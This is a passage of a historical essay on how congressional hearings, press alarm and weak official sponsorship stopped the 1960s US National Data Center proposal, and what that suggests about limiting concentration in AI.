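# How the US National Data Center was stopped in the 1960s, and what that suggests about limiting concentration in AI

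## The plan for a National Data Center

The National Data Center was a proposed computer facility that would have held copies of the US government's statistical records and matched them with one another for research. A committee of economists proposed it in April 1965. The Bureau of the Budget, the White House agency that became the Office of Management and Budget in 1970, took up the idea and commissioned two more studies. In the summer of 1966, two congressional subcommittees questioned the planners about privacy, and newspapers across the country attacked the Center as Big Brother. The Bureau let the plan lapse over the next two years, and Congress never voted on it.

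The economists wanted something like a reference library for magnetic tapes, and one of the studies put the cost of a first collection at only about $260,000, but much of the public came to believe that the government was about to open a file on every citizen. *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976) counts the episode among the federal government's first major rejections of a technological advance. The study, an MIT thesis, draws on interviews with eight of the economists and officials involved. People who fear that a few companies will control the most powerful AI systems now ask whether hearings and a hostile press could again keep a system from being built. The answer depends on what the Center was meant to be, which its own supporters disagreed about, and on what stopped it.

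### The records the government held

The United States had no single statistical office in 1965. Twenty federal agencies kept more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 reels of computer tape. The Budget Bureau made an inventory of these holdings with the National Archives, and *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968) summarized it for Congress. One reel could hold the data from more than 100,000 cards, so all the cards would have fit on roughly a thousand reels.

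Four reviews between 1903 and 1948 urged the government to centralize its statistics, but the work became more scattered. In 1934, the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Department of Agriculture accounted for 92 percent of federal spending on major statistical programs. By 1966, Yorsz reports, their share had fallen to 60 percent. Each new social program needed its own figures, and the agency that ran the program usually collected them.

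Computers added a new reason for the old complaint. When clerks sorted cards by hand or machine, an agency gathered data for one or two tables, printed the tables and threw out the cards to make room. With tape, it could keep the raw records and analyze them again for other purposes at little extra cost. Tax policy was an early example. Officials had once estimated the effect of a new tax law from published totals. With a computer, they could take a sample of 100,000 returns, recompute each one under the proposed law, and see who would gain or lose and how much revenue would change. Records of individual people, households or firms are called microdata, and economists wanted many more of them. So did the White House. Charles Schultze, an economist who directed the Budget Bureau, told President Lyndon Johnson in November 1965 that a data center would help in planning the Great Society, Johnson's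 set of programs on poverty, health, education and housing.

*Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013) traces the proposal to the 1959 meeting of the American Economic Association. The association's executive committee wanted better access to government data but had no means of pursuing it, so it passed the matter to the Social Science Research Council. The council set up a committee under Richard Ruggles, an economist at Yale, which spent about three years visiting agencies. The committee found that agencies destroyed raw data once they had published their tables. Staff often corrected errors during a calculation but left them on the tape. Outsiders had no catalogue of the tapes that existed. Many agencies had also promised respondents that nobody else, including other agencies, would see their answers.

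### What the three reports proposed

Ruggles's committee delivered its report in April 1965. It asked the Budget Bureau to establish a Federal Data Center immediately and to make agencies preserve important data in usable form. A third recommendation, for a clearing house to coordinate scholars' requests, concerned the universities. The Center would have authority to obtain a clean copy of any tape a federal agency produced, while the agency kept its own. It would have computers and a staff of subject specialists. A scholar who wanted an analysis of confidential records would pay the Center to run it and would receive only the results. The committee compared the Center's role to that of the Library of Congress.

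The report only sketched the Center, in less than two of its fifteen pages, and left open what it would hold, how it would operate and where in the government it would sit. But Ruggles had the definite aim of bringing the government's microdata together in one place and, as far as possible, joining them into a single file.

The committee addressed privacy in a few sentences about confidentiality. It noted that the government had collected much of the data under a pledge not to disclose them, and argued that releasing totals or disguising individual records would keep the pledge. It did not discuss what might follow from combining the records.

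The Budget Bureau next hired Edgar Dunn, a former Commerce Department official then at the research organization Resources for the Future, to review the idea. Dunn worked on the review part-time for six months and reported at the end of 1965. It cost less than $12,000 in total. He agreed with the committee about the problem but proposed a different solution. He argued that moving tapes into one building would achieve little if each agency kept classifying people, places and firms in its own way. "Record association is the paramount need," he wrote. If agencies followed common standards, a central office could borrow the tapes it needed for each job and return them. Dunn therefore proposed a National Data *Service* Center, which would set standards, keep a catalogue, carry out analyses for users, and store only the tapes that were historically valuable or in constant demand.

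Dunn also attached prices, which he described as very rough:

| Part of the plan | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Catalogue and reference service | $2 million a year for up to five years |
| Full archive of about 20,000 reels | $3 million to $3.5 million over three to five years |
| First archive of about 9,000 reels | $260,000, within a year |
| Analyses and other services for users | $1 million to $2 million a year at first, rising to about $10 million |

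The first archive did the plan a good deal of harm. Dunn recommended that the agencies begin on it at once, and said the Budget Bureau could probably pay for it from contingency funds under existing authority, without asking Congress. Years later he explained that he had picked those 9,000 reels mainly because they were already clean and cheap to copy, and because he wanted to save them before their owners erased them, so that someone could decide afterwards which were worth keeping. He conceded that his report had not made this clear. A call to collect nearly a third of the government's tapes, as the start of an archive of 20,000, looked to a reader in 1966 like exactly the large central store that Dunn had argued against.

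Dunn wrote only briefly about privacy. He listed one of the new office's services under the unfortunate name "disclosure by-passing", meaning that the computer would turn sensitive records into tables that identified nobody, so the records themselves never had to leave. He added that researchers did not want microdata in order to learn about particular people. In an appendix, specialists at the National Bureau of Standards wrote that staff would audit results for confidentiality before release. They admitted that this raised hard problems but were confident that mathematics and computer science would solve them. Dunn also expected that a new law would eventually let agencies hand over both their records and their legal duty to protect them.

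The last report came out in October 1966, three months after the House hearings, from a task force led by the economist Carl Kaysen. Ruggles was a member and, by Yorsz's account, the report's principal author. The report returned to the idea of a large central store. The Center would bring together in one facility all the large-scale demographic, economic and social data that the government produced, integrate them "to the maximum feasible extent", and open them to users inside government and to qualified users outside for a fee. A new Director of the Federal Statistical System, in the Executive Office of the President, would oversee the Center and the Census Bureau, which would have equal rank. The task force argued for the plan on grounds of economy, saying that shared records would spare people and firms from answering the same questions twice and would cut the cost of processing and storage.

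Kaysen's group went further on privacy than its predecessors had. Its members said they agreed unanimously that no agency or other user should be able to use the data in a way that violated an individual's right to privacy, and they wanted the Center to set and enforce one disclosure standard for everybody. This answered the complaint that the planners had ignored privacy, but it would have made the Center responsible for protecting the records as well as for widening their use.

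### Why a researcher who wants averages needs names

All three reports depended on record linkage, which means matching records about the same person or firm across separate files. The planners assumed it was necessary, but it alarmed outsiders. Yorsz gives the example of an economist who wants to know what multiple of its yearly income a family spends on a house, and how that multiple changes as families get richer. One agency has a tape with the names, addresses and incomes of everyone in a certain city. Another has a tape with the names, addresses and house values.

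Suppose the city has only three families, with these invented figures:

| Family | Yearly income | Value of house | House value ÷ income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | $4,000 | $12,000 | 3.0 |
| Baker | $8,000 | $16,000 | 2.0 |
| Clark | $12,000 | $20,000 | 1.7 |

If each agency publishes only its average, the economist learns that the average income is $8,000 and the average house is worth $16,000, and will guess that families spend twice their income on a house. The average of the three real ratios is about 2.2, and the economist cannot tell from the published figures that the ratio falls as income rises. The published figures would be the same if the Adams family lived in the $20,000 house and the Clarks in the $12,000 one, though the ratios would then be 5, 2 and 1. Handing over both full lists of numbers without the names does not help, because nothing on the lists shows which income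 goes with which house. Somebody has to match the two tapes family by family, so the tapes must carry a name, an address or some other identifier.

The economist needs only the ratios, so once the computer has matched the records, the Center can release those and withhold everything else. But the matched tape now has a line that combines the Adamses' name, income and house value, which neither agency's tape did. If the Center expects to add Social Security earnings next year, it has to keep the name, or a code that stands for it, to match the new records. Ruggles had to explain this at the House hearings. Many of the congressmen thought a file that kept names was no longer statistical.

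The Ruggles committee had cited a known way of making microdata safe. The Census Bureau had released a sample of household records from the 1960 census with the detailed geography removed, so that no user could trace a record to a household. But the details that allow someone to trace a record also allow a researcher to match it to records in other files, so a file without them is useful by itself and nearly useless for linkage. Sampling also makes linkage harder. If two agencies each keep one family in a thousand, chosen independently, only about one family in a million will be in both files. The agencies can avoid this by agreeing to follow the same families, but then they need a shared identifier again.

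### Statistical, administrative and intelligence records

The planners believed that distinguishing between kinds of records answered most of the worry. The privacy scholar Alan Westin sets out this distinction most fully, in a scheme that Yorsz adopts. An **administrative record** comes from a transaction, such as getting married, obtaining a license or borrowing money, and an office uses it to deal with the person concerned. An **intelligence record** exists so that someone can judge or investigate a named person. Examples include police investigation files, security clearance files and consumer credit reports, and much of their content comes from informants and investigators. A **statistical record** usually starts with a census or survey, and its keepers use it only to compute totals, averages and similar figures. They eventually remove the person's identity, or replace the name with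 a code and lock up the key elsewhere.

Federal statisticians strictly followed the rule that data could move from administrative files into statistical ones under controlled conditions, but never back. Raymond Bowman, who ran the Budget Bureau's Office of Statistical Standards, thought the first two reports did not discuss this rule because it was so ingrained that there seemed no need to.

Yorsz maintains that the Center's proponents never envisaged a mass transfer of administrative and intelligence files into it. The evidence supports this for intelligence files. Bowman ruled them out in 1966. Charles Zwick, soon to be director of the Budget Bureau, did the same in an August 1967 speech that Chartrand summarizes. Zwick also promised that the Center would hold only a sample of individuals and firms. The claim is harder to accept for administrative records. Of the roughly 9,000 reels in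 Dunn's first archive, 5,300 held tax data and 1,900 held Social Security data, so about four in five came from agencies that keep records to tax people or pay them benefits. Kaysen's task force asked outright for data from the government's "administrative processes" as well as from its surveys.

So even an accurate reading of the reports could make a critic uneasy. The Center would have held tax and Social Security data, with identifiers, in an office that existed to join such files together. The records would have been statistical only because the staff used them that way. The staff, or a later government, could have used the same tapes to look people up. The planners relied on law and professional habit to prevent that, and they could point to the Census Bureau, where both had worked well. But they had not yet written any such law for the Center, and people outside their profession had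 no particular reason to trust its habits.

### A plan that never became a bill

Johnson's name is attached to the affair, and it is easy to suppose that he sent Congress a bill for the Center and that Congress defeated it. Neither thing happened. In December 1965 the White House announced the task force that Kaysen would lead, with a statement from Johnson that new technology could make government statistics more efficient and more useful. The Budget Bureau never got as far as drafting a request. Bowman tried to tell the House subcommittee that the idea was nowhere near ready for Congress to approve or fund. The main dates, most of them from Kraus, are these:

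- **1959:** The American Economic Association's executive committee asks the Social Science Research Council to look into access to government data.
- **April 1965:** The Ruggles committee recommends a data center.
- **December 1965:** Dunn's review is complete, and Johnson announces the task force.
- **1966:** A House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey holds hearings in July; Kaysen's task force reports in October.
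- **August 1968:** The same House subcommittee recommends postponing any center until its designers have fully explored the technical protection of privacy.
- **1974:** Congress passes the Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals.

Applying this history to AI requires a few more terms. *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The chips that provide it are housed in *AI data centers*, which have little in common with the Center proposed in 1965 except the name. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few organizations control the total supply of AI capability, data or compute. The Center would have concentrated data in the government, whereas the present worry is mostly about private companies, and at least as much about compute and capability as about data.

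Four accounts of the Center's failure lead to different expectations about AI. In one, Congress and the press stopped a plan that would otherwise have gone ahead. In another, the plan was already likely to fail because hardly any officials wanted it enough to fight for it. A more pessimistic account is that stopping the Center made little difference, since other public and private databases later had the effects its critics had feared. Finally, some people think the country would have been better off if the critics had won strict outside supervision of a public center instead of stopping it.

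## The view that Congress and the press stopped it

Most accounts attribute the Center's failure to its opponents. Yorsz concludes that pressure from Congress and near-unanimous condemnation in the press were enough to halt the plan. Acker (2025), in *How "Archive" Became a Verb*, writes that "the alarmists won." Reporters at the time saw it the same way. In a May 1968 story for the New York Times News Service, carried in New Zealand by the N.Z. Press Association as *Americans on File*, one reporter wrote that the plan had run into "a wall of hostility" and named Congressman Cornelius Gallagher as the biggest reason. The reporter counted five government reports in two years that had favored the idea.

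### The hearings of July 1966

Gallagher's subcommittee had recently investigated federal agencies' use of lie detectors and personality tests on employees and job applicants when he took up the Center. In the Senate, Edward Long of Missouri was investigating wiretaps and hidden microphones, and Sam Ervin of North Carolina had worked for at least eight years on the privacy of government employees. Popular books such as Vance Packard's *The Naked Society* (1964) had spread the same worries outside Congress. The economists knew little of this when they proposed a large computerized store of personal records to a Congress that was already looking for invasions of privacy.

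Long's subcommittee was the first to examine the plan, in June 1966. It heard Edgar Dunn for a few hours during five days of hearings that were mostly about electronic bugging. Dunn talked about the public benefits of better statistics and played down the privacy question. In a June 16 memorandum that Kraus found in the Budget Bureau's files, Dunn told Charles Zwick and Carl Kaysen that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had set off the controversy.

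The House hearings, from July 26 to 28, dealt with the Center alone. The subcommittee's three members were Gallagher and Benjamin Rosenthal of New York, both Democrats, and Frank Horton, a New York Republican. Gallagher said he wanted to create "a climate of concern" that would lead to guidelines, so that the government could protect confidential records while working more efficiently and helping scholars. But he also called the thought of all those records in one package "appalling." Rosenthal said he felt "intense apprehension." Horton feared that computers would come to treat people as machines and pick their schooling, their jobs and "even the girl we marry."

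Eight witnesses appeared. Packard and Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, spoke on the first day. Raymond Bowman of the Budget Bureau testified for the whole second morning, and Richard Ruggles and Dunn testified together that afternoon. On the last day, the subcommittee heard two computer specialists, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, and then Robert Gallati, who ran New York State's computerized identification and intelligence system and mainly described how it worked. Packard, Reich, Baran and Squires all criticized the plan. As Yorsz points out, nobody asked any witness from outside the executive branch how a center might improve the government's statistics, so the case for the Center came only from the people who had proposed it.

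### What the critics argued, and what the officials replied

Packard listed the records that an ordinary person leaves behind: birth certificates, tax returns, school grades and IQ scores, driving records, hospital files, even the inventories that moving companies make of household goods. People tolerated each of these where it was. Anyone who wanted a full profile had to find the right offices and get something out of each one, and that effort protected privacy. Yorsz calls the bureaucracy "one of the best safeguards of personal privacy." A central file would remove that protection as soon as it opened, before anyone had misused it. Packard suspected that Big Brother, if he ever came to America, would turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency." Bowman replied that a statistical center would have no interest in dossiers and could protect privacy with the same procedures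 as the Census Bureau. Ruggles told another committee in 1967 that centralizing files could even increase protection in places where there had been flagrant abuses. Both replies were about how the Center would behave, and did not address Packard's complaint that it would make full profiles easy to assemble.

The critics also expected a central file to be more misleading than the files it came from. To save money, its staff would copy the main facts from each source and leave out the supporting detail. A man who had once had two or three speeding tickets, or had failed to pay some parking fines, might then appear to have a criminal record, because the entry, though accurate as far as it went, would not explain the charges. Dunn's general answer was that statistical systems and intelligence systems differ in what they produce. By that reasoning, the driver's entry would slightly distort an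 average but not harm him, because nobody would look him up. This answer works if the records continue to be used only for statistics, which the subcommittee doubted.

Reich was more worried about the people who would read the output. He often filled in evaluation forms for students applying for jobs or graduate school. An employer who received one could weigh it against other evidence, call Reich to ask what he meant, or let the student respond. Once the same form was in a central file, he thought, people would accept it without question. The student might have no right to see it, and it would still be easy to find ten years later, when ordinarily nobody would have looked for it. Three days before the hearings opened, John Macy, chairman of the Civil Service Commission, had published an article in the *Saturday Review* praising computers that graded examinations, mailed out the results and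 searched personnel records for the best man for a job, almost without human help. Gallagher, Packard and Reich had all read the article and took it as a sign that machines were taking over decisions about people. In a November 1967 cover story for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ*, the law professor Arthur Miller gave the example of someone who gets the entry "associates with known criminals" merely for exchanging Christmas cards with a person under surveillance, loses a government job or grant because of it, and never learns why. The officials could answer only that such files would stay out of a statistical center, and Bowman could not define to the subcommittee's satisfaction which files those were.

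Gallagher accepted that nobody had proposed a dossier center, but he told the House in August 1966 that he was worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by." This was the critics' best argument because it held even if the planners were honest. The planners themselves said that records become more useful when joined to other records, so each new file would strengthen the case for adding another. The officials answered that professional tradition and the law would guard against misuse. Bowman wanted a statute with heavy penalties for disclosure, modeled on the Census Bureau's, and Dunn maintained in 1967 that people overestimated the temptation to pervert a statistical system. Yorsz observes that Congress was familiar with more of the bureaucracy than the statisticians were. The Census Bureau had an excellent record of keeping secrets, but the Internal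 Revenue Service had a very bad one. More than half of the tapes in Dunn's first archive held tax data, so it was reasonable to consider both agencies' records. Yorsz adds that the statisticians had not considered how their traditions might change inside a new, centralized institution.

Baran and Squires then told the subcommittee that no system could be made safe from a determined intruder. They described several ways to make breaking in harder, including codes to scramble the data and programs to watch for suspicious series of questions. To see why a series matters, suppose a center refuses to give figures for any group of fewer than ten people. A user asks for the total income of the eleven doctors in a town, then for the total income of the ten who are under seventy. Both requests obey the rule, but subtracting one answer from the other gives the income of the oldest doctor. A blog post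 on the history of computer security, *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), reprints Baran's other suggestions. He wanted outside auditors to check the programs for a "secret door" left by a programmer, a log of who had asked for what, and a human operator to step in when one file drew an unusual number of inquiries. But a clever programmer with access to the machine and enough time would still get through, so Baran thought the most one could do was make breaking in cost more than the information was worth.

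Horton asked whether Congress could pass a law requiring a computer that would produce only statistics. Baran said that it perhaps could, if you already knew every question you would want to ask in the future, but that otherwise you had to keep the information in raw form. This was a central problem for the plan, because the economists wanted the Center for questions that nobody had thought of yet. Baran also agreed with Horton that there was not enough technical knowledge to protect people in computerized systems. Dunn did not really dispute this. He conceded that an intruder could always get in, but said that a well-designed system would make the effort so expensive that the intruder would look elsewhere. That was close to Baran's own standard, but they disagreed about whether it was good enough for the tax records of the whole country.

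Bowman did the officials the most damage when he explained why the first two reports barely covered privacy. The people working on the plan, he said, "sort of assumed that it really didn't have to be discussed," and he was very sorry. He also seemed unfamiliar with Dunn's cost estimates and the list of 9,000 tapes. Statisticians would have recognized his answer about privacy as honest, but to the subcommittee it suggested that the planners had not thought about the matter. Dunn later called his own neglect of the subject "a gigantic oversight." Kaysen added an annex on privacy to his task force's report that October, and warned Zwick that it might need toning down because he had "kind of got mad at Gallagher."

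### Who joined the opposition

The press took the critics' side almost without exception. Time magazine, giving Gallagher's view of the Center, called it a "computerized fact vampire." Headlines in smaller papers included "A Giant Peeping Tom" and "Big Brother Never Rests." Yorsz found one article in favor of the plan, in the *Wall Street Journal*, which then published an editorial against it. Coverage continued for two years and reached *Look*, *Newsweek* and *Playboy*. Arno Press, a commercial publisher, reissued the House Committee on Government Operations' hearing transcript, *The computer and invasion of privacy* (1967), as a book.

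The opponents had little in common politically, and each group feared something different. Civil libertarians such as Reich and Miller worried that officials might judge people by files those people could not see or correct. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the Center would give the White House the power of a police state. The *Wall Street Journal* recalled that federal agencies had been known to harass businesses as well as individuals, and urged Congress to kill the Budget Bureau's "incipient octopus." The *New York Times* was concerned about the FBI, which monitored what people read and which organizations they joined. A writer in the *Chicago Sentinel* imagined an official pushing a button to get a list of all Zionists, integrationists, pacifists, Seventh-day Adventists or Roman Catholics.

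The Daughters of the American Revolution, a conservative women's society, passed a resolution in 1967 that mentioned blackmail. Rabbi Norman Lamm found no technical legal objection to the Center but thought Jewish law and universal morality must reject it as abhorrent. Canon Michael Hamilton, preaching at Washington Cathedral, asked what would happen if a tyrant gained control of the files. Ordinary people wrote to Congress, the Budget Bureau and the president. A man in Elmhurst, Illinois, told Johnson that a lost or inaccurate record could accidentally harm the person it described. According to the catalogue entry *Privacy*, most of the correspondence in Gallagher's folder on the Center concerns constituents' opposition.

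It helped that opponents only had to agree on opposing the data center. A conservative who distrusted Johnson's social programs and a liberal who distrusted the FBI could both object to it. The plan's only source of support in Congress was the Joint Economic Committee, which held its own hearings in 1967 and urged the government to set up a national statistical center. The committee argued that existing figures were inadequate for making policy, but few people write to Congress about that problem.

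Some of the alarm was excessive. Acker considers the talk of "1984 by 1970" highly implausible, since studies of the agencies found that most lacked comprehensive information about where their data came from or how they stored it. Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* describes a 1968 *Look* article that told readers "any snooper with a computer" could find out whether their sister had had an illegitimate baby at fifteen. None of the three reports called for collecting such facts. But these exaggerations still put pressure on the Budget Bureau.

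### How the pressure worked

Each time the opponents called the planners to testify and publicized the answers, the officials made a concession. The opponents never won a vote or a lawsuit, and no law forbade the Center. In February 1967, Charles Schultze, the Budget Bureau's director, met Gallagher and agreed that the Center, if approved, would hold only statistical summaries and samples. The next month, Gallagher announced that Schultze had promised to take no further action until the Bureau had fully studied the consequences.

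Long kept up the pressure from the Senate. His staff had surveyed the agencies in 1966 and counted more than three billion records on individuals, many of them irrelevant to the government's work and some covered by confidentiality rules that nobody enforced. In March 1967 he held two days of hearings on the Center, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Privacy* (1967), and questioned Kaysen about his report. When the subcommittee returned to computers and privacy in 1968, it looked well beyond the government's statistics. Armer's testimony, *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (1968), for example, covered electronic payments.

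The plan that officials described by the summer of 1967 was much smaller than the one Kaysen's task force had put forward the previous autumn:

| | Kaysen's task force, October 1966 | Budget Bureau officials, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | All large-scale demographic, economic and social data | Summaries, and records on a sample of people and firms |
| Place in government | A new office equal in rank to the Census Bureau | Possibly inside an existing agency |
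| What users would get | Ready access to the data, within disclosure law | Summaries and the results of analyses |

Sampling left room for some record linkage, but it ended Ruggles's hope of a single file that covered everyone.

Yorsz dates the end of the idea to the autumn of 1966, but the Budget Bureau's papers, which Kraus used and Yorsz did not cite, show that officials kept working on it for more than a year afterward. In July 1967 the Bureau asked a group of government statisticians to pick the hundred most important statistical series for central storage. In August, Schultze told Zwick to prepare a detailed technical plan. Late in the year, Bowman began drafting a Federal Statistical Service Center Act, although he admitted that he did not know how to write privacy safeguards into it. The bill never reached Congress. In the spring of 1968, Zwick, by then the Bureau's director, told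 Gallagher that his staff would first prepare a "specific, concrete plan" and show it to interested parties, and that with so much else to do they were unlikely to finish soon. Gallagher said he was "frankly delighted." The hearings made the planned Center smaller and added so many conditions that a busy agency kept putting it off.

The House subcommittee's report came in August 1968, after Zwick had announced the delay, so it confirmed the outcome more than it caused it. The subcommittee saw "a grave threat" to constitutional guarantees in the data bank idea and recommended that work stop until the planners had fully explored how to protect privacy and could guarantee that protection as far as possible. It said that any eventual center should belong to an independent commission and keep its data in aggregate form, so that nobody could identify an individual. This last condition would have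 ruled out all matching of records, and with it the center that the economists wanted.

### Whether the Budget Bureau could have gone ahead without Congress

Part of the plan probably didn't need an act of Congress. This makes the hearings more important to the story, because Congress could not have stopped that part simply by refusing to pass a bill. Dunn had thought that the Bureau could pay the $260,000 for the first archive out of existing funds. In December 1966, five months after the House hearings, the Commerce Department's general counsel, Robert Giles, advised Secretary John Connor that the government could place the Center in the department without new legislation. Connor favored doing so.

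Giles's opinion dealt with where the Center would sit, which was the easier part. Dunn expected the complete system to need a new law, and confidentiality rules might have delayed even the first archive, which was to include tax and Social Security tapes. The later stages were too expensive to pay for out of contingency funds. Still, the Bureau could plausibly have opened an office, copied some of the less sensitive tapes and gone to Congress once the office had users. It would then have been harder to stop than a proposal. The House hearings ended that opportunity, but the Bureau had not started on the archive in the seven months between Dunn's report and the hearings.

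### Whether better preparation would have saved it

Yorsz considers whether the planners were unlucky in their timing. With another year, they might have settled their differences, drawn a clear line between statistical and intelligence records, and promised Congress that nothing would go ahead without safeguards. He concludes that the plan still would not have won approval, given how people felt about privacy at the time. Many thought centralization undesirable in itself, and arguments about efficiency could not overcome the fear of Big Brother.

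He may be right, but his evidence is weaker than his conclusion suggests. He infers what the public felt from what newspapers printed, and acknowledges that his argument depends on the press being "any reflection of popular sentiment." He cites no opinion poll. Most of the editorials that Kraus quotes survive in the *Congressional Record*, where Gallagher had them reprinted, and Gallagher had no reason to look hard for editorials that supported the plan. People who write to a congressman about a data center are not a representative sample of the public either. Yorsz interviewed economists and officials but nobody from Congress or the press, and those who had favored the plan, such as Ruggles and Dunn, had some reason to believe that nothing they could have said would have helped.

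Some evidence also suggests that a different plan might have met a different response. Some newspaper critics asked for legal checks, such as a right to inspect one's own file, rather than for the government to abandon the idea. Canon Hamilton, after his warning about tyrants, told his congregation that the nation should cautiously continue with the Center. The American Statistical Association supported the proposal in principle but complained that Kaysen's recommendations went "too far, too fast." No amount of preparation seems likely to have won approval for one file on everybody, with names attached. The hearings did not test whether the public would have refused a small center with strict rules.

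Applied to AI, this view predicts that alarm can stop a project if it comes early and from both parties. Opponents need a forum where the planners have to answer questions, and a sponsor that would rather delay than fight. They don't have to win a vote or agree on what is wrong. A government plan to pool records for training an AI model, or to build a single national system, could be stopped the same way while it was still only a plan. The Center had no building, staff or users when its critics objected, so the Budget Bureau lost only a proposal by giving way.

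## The view that it failed because few officials wanted it

The Budget Bureau gave way to Gallagher with little resistance, perhaps because it had never much wanted the Center. On this view, the hearings ended a plan that had only a handful of backers and no agency's support. Most of the evidence comes from Yorsz's interviews with participants. He found that few people in the executive branch had noticed the plan by mid-1966, and he calls the commitment of those who had "half-hearted at best." He does not fully accept this view, since he thought that even a united executive branch would have lost.

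### Who was for it

Charles Schultze, the Budget Bureau's director, knew Richard Ruggles professionally and liked his proposal. But Schultze was responsible for the whole federal budget, and the work fell to Raymond Bowman's Office of Statistical Standards. Yorsz describes Bowman as a cautious career official who commissioned Edgar Dunn's review because Schultze's office suggested it. Bowman took no part in the review and had little to do with either Dunn or Ruggles. The review cost less than $12,000, which also suggests limited enthusiasm. Dunn recommended two steps the Bureau could take at once, setting common standards and collecting the first 9,000 reels, but Bowman took neither.

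Bowman's office was also a weak sponsor. It began in 1933 as a board that could advise agencies but not command them. Congress gave it real powers in 1942, including the power to make one agency share information with another, and expanded them in 1950. But after the Korean War its staff shrank from sixty to fewer than forty, and Yorsz says it never pursued coordination very vigorously again.

The statistical agencies, which had already outlasted several calls for centralization, mostly ignored the plan. Agencies that ran programs wanted to control their own figures because they expected a central office to meet their needs more slowly. Many statisticians thought American statistics were already the best in the world and attributed the demand for centralization to a taste for tidiness. Yorsz records no privacy campaign against any of the earlier proposals. This is probably the best evidence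 for the view, since it suggests that plans of this kind usually failed even without privacy opposition.

The evidence about Bowman himself is less clear. Yorsz's list of interviewees includes Schultze, Charles Zwick, Dunn, Ruggles and Morris Hansen of the Census Bureau but not Bowman, so his account of Bowman comes from people around him. Bowman appears more interested in the papers that Kraus cites. In December 1965, he wrote to Senator William Proxmire about the need for a national statistical data center. The next month he told Carl Kaysen's task force that the Center should have autonomy and would need "imaginative and energetic promotion" from a director with no ties to any existing agency. Chartrand lists a speech on the Center's purposes and structure that Bowman gave to a lawyers' association in San Francisco in July 1967, a year after Yorsz says he gave up on it. Bowman seems to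 have believed in the idea but to have been bad at selling it, and he never strongly endorsed it even in his testimony to Gallagher.

The plan's supporters also disagreed about what they were supporting. Ruggles wanted a large data store and Dunn a small one, but the two men testified side by side, and Congress and the press took them for advocates of the same giant data bank. Dunn therefore had to answer criticism of a scheme he had argued against, and his smaller alternative was never considered separately.

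The wider profession was also divided. Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton, told the Joint Economic Committee in 1967 that the collection might grow so large that Congress would refuse to pay for it. Ewan Clague, a former commissioner of labor statistics, supported a center but doubted that outsiders could make good use of raw data without experienced help. A few years later, Theodore Woolsey, the director of the National Center for Health Statistics, called the proponents of data banks "wildly optimistic about what is really available."

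### Hansen's objection

The Census Bureau was the only statistical agency to take an early interest, but Hansen, its chief statistician, opposed a large central data store. He argued that matching two files person by person is slow and expensive, even when both use the same format and categories.

Yorsz illustrates the problem with one tape of names and incomes and another of names and property values. Suppose each tape has two John Smiths. The program can throw out all the John Smiths, or join the first one on one tape to the first one on the other, who may be a different person. Addresses help unless someone has moved. The same man may also appear as Jim Smith, Jimmy Smith and Jimmy S. Smith, and people misspell names on forms.

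Each way of handling these cases has a drawback. A strict rule, which accepts a match only if the name and address agree exactly, loses everyone who has recently moved or changed their name. These people probably differ from the rest of the population, so the matched file no longer represents it. A loose rule keeps more of them but sometimes joins one person's income to another person's house, which has the same effect as putting the Adams family in the Clarks' house in the earlier example.

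Mistakes also accumulate. Say a program finds the right record for 95 people in every 100 each time it adds a file, and that its mistakes in one file have nothing to do with its mistakes in the next. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

| Files added to the first | Share of people with every record correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |

Ruggles hoped to join as many as possible of the government's 600 or so major data sets.

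Yorsz groups Dunn and Hansen as technical critics of Ruggles, but Hansen's argument also counts against Dunn. Hansen expected matching to stay difficult even after the agencies adopted the common standards Dunn wanted.

He objected more to the scale of the plan than to matching records. The Census Bureau had used tax and Social Security records to check incomes reported in the 1950 census. In a small study, clerks can look into doubtful cases one at a time, but this is impractical for a file on the whole country. The Census Bureau's director, Ross Eckler, was also cautious, telling Bowman in October 1965 that a general-purpose system would first need "a great deal of definitional and developmental research." In January 1967, the bureau told a committee of economists that matching most government records was impossible with the records and computers of the time, and that matching the rest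 would be very costly.

The Census Bureau also had its position as the leading statistical agency to protect, and a large store of data outside its control would have made it less important. Ruggles thought this was the real reason for Hansen's opposition. It may have played a part, but the John Smith problem was real whatever Hansen's motives. Eckler's conduct is easier to read as self-interest. In January 1966 he wrote to a Commerce Department official that he supported the task force's aims, and that the Census Bureau was already doing similar work and ought to do more of it. When senators asked him in 1967 whether he favored a data center, he replied that this was for the executive branch to decide, although he ran one of its largest statistical agencies.

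### The task force as a way around the opposition

By Yorsz's account, Ruggles persuaded Schultze to commission a third study to win support for his own position against Dunn and Hansen. Schultze appointed Kaysen as chair, whom Ruggles knew to be sympathetic. The report, mostly Ruggles's work, left out the technical objections instead of rebutting them. It bypassed the Census Bureau by keeping the Center outside the Bureau's control.

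Yorsz thinks the economists wanted an institution that would serve academic users first. A center that borrowed its tapes would have had to keep the lenders happy, and one inside an existing agency would have had to put that agency's work first. This motive would explain a report that otherwise looks politically careless.

The dates fit his story only loosely. Schultze wrote to Johnson on November 3, 1965, about the need for a task force, when Dunn was just finishing his review. Schultze could have known what Dunn thought, because Dunn had sent Bowman a progress report in June. But none of the documents Kraus cites describes the task force as a way to bypass anyone, so the evidence for that motive is what participants told Yorsz about ten years later.

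Whatever the motive, the report threatened the offices whose help the Center most needed. The Census Bureau would have had to share its rank with a new agency. Bowman's office would have moved out of the Budget Bureau to work under the proposed director of the whole statistical system. An earlier version put the Bureau of Labor Statistics under the same director, and Bowman wrote to Schultze that he was "particularly disturbed" by the suggestion. He sent the letter on July 26, 1966, the day the House hearings opened and Vance Packard testified about Big Brother. Bowman was due to defend the plan the next morning.

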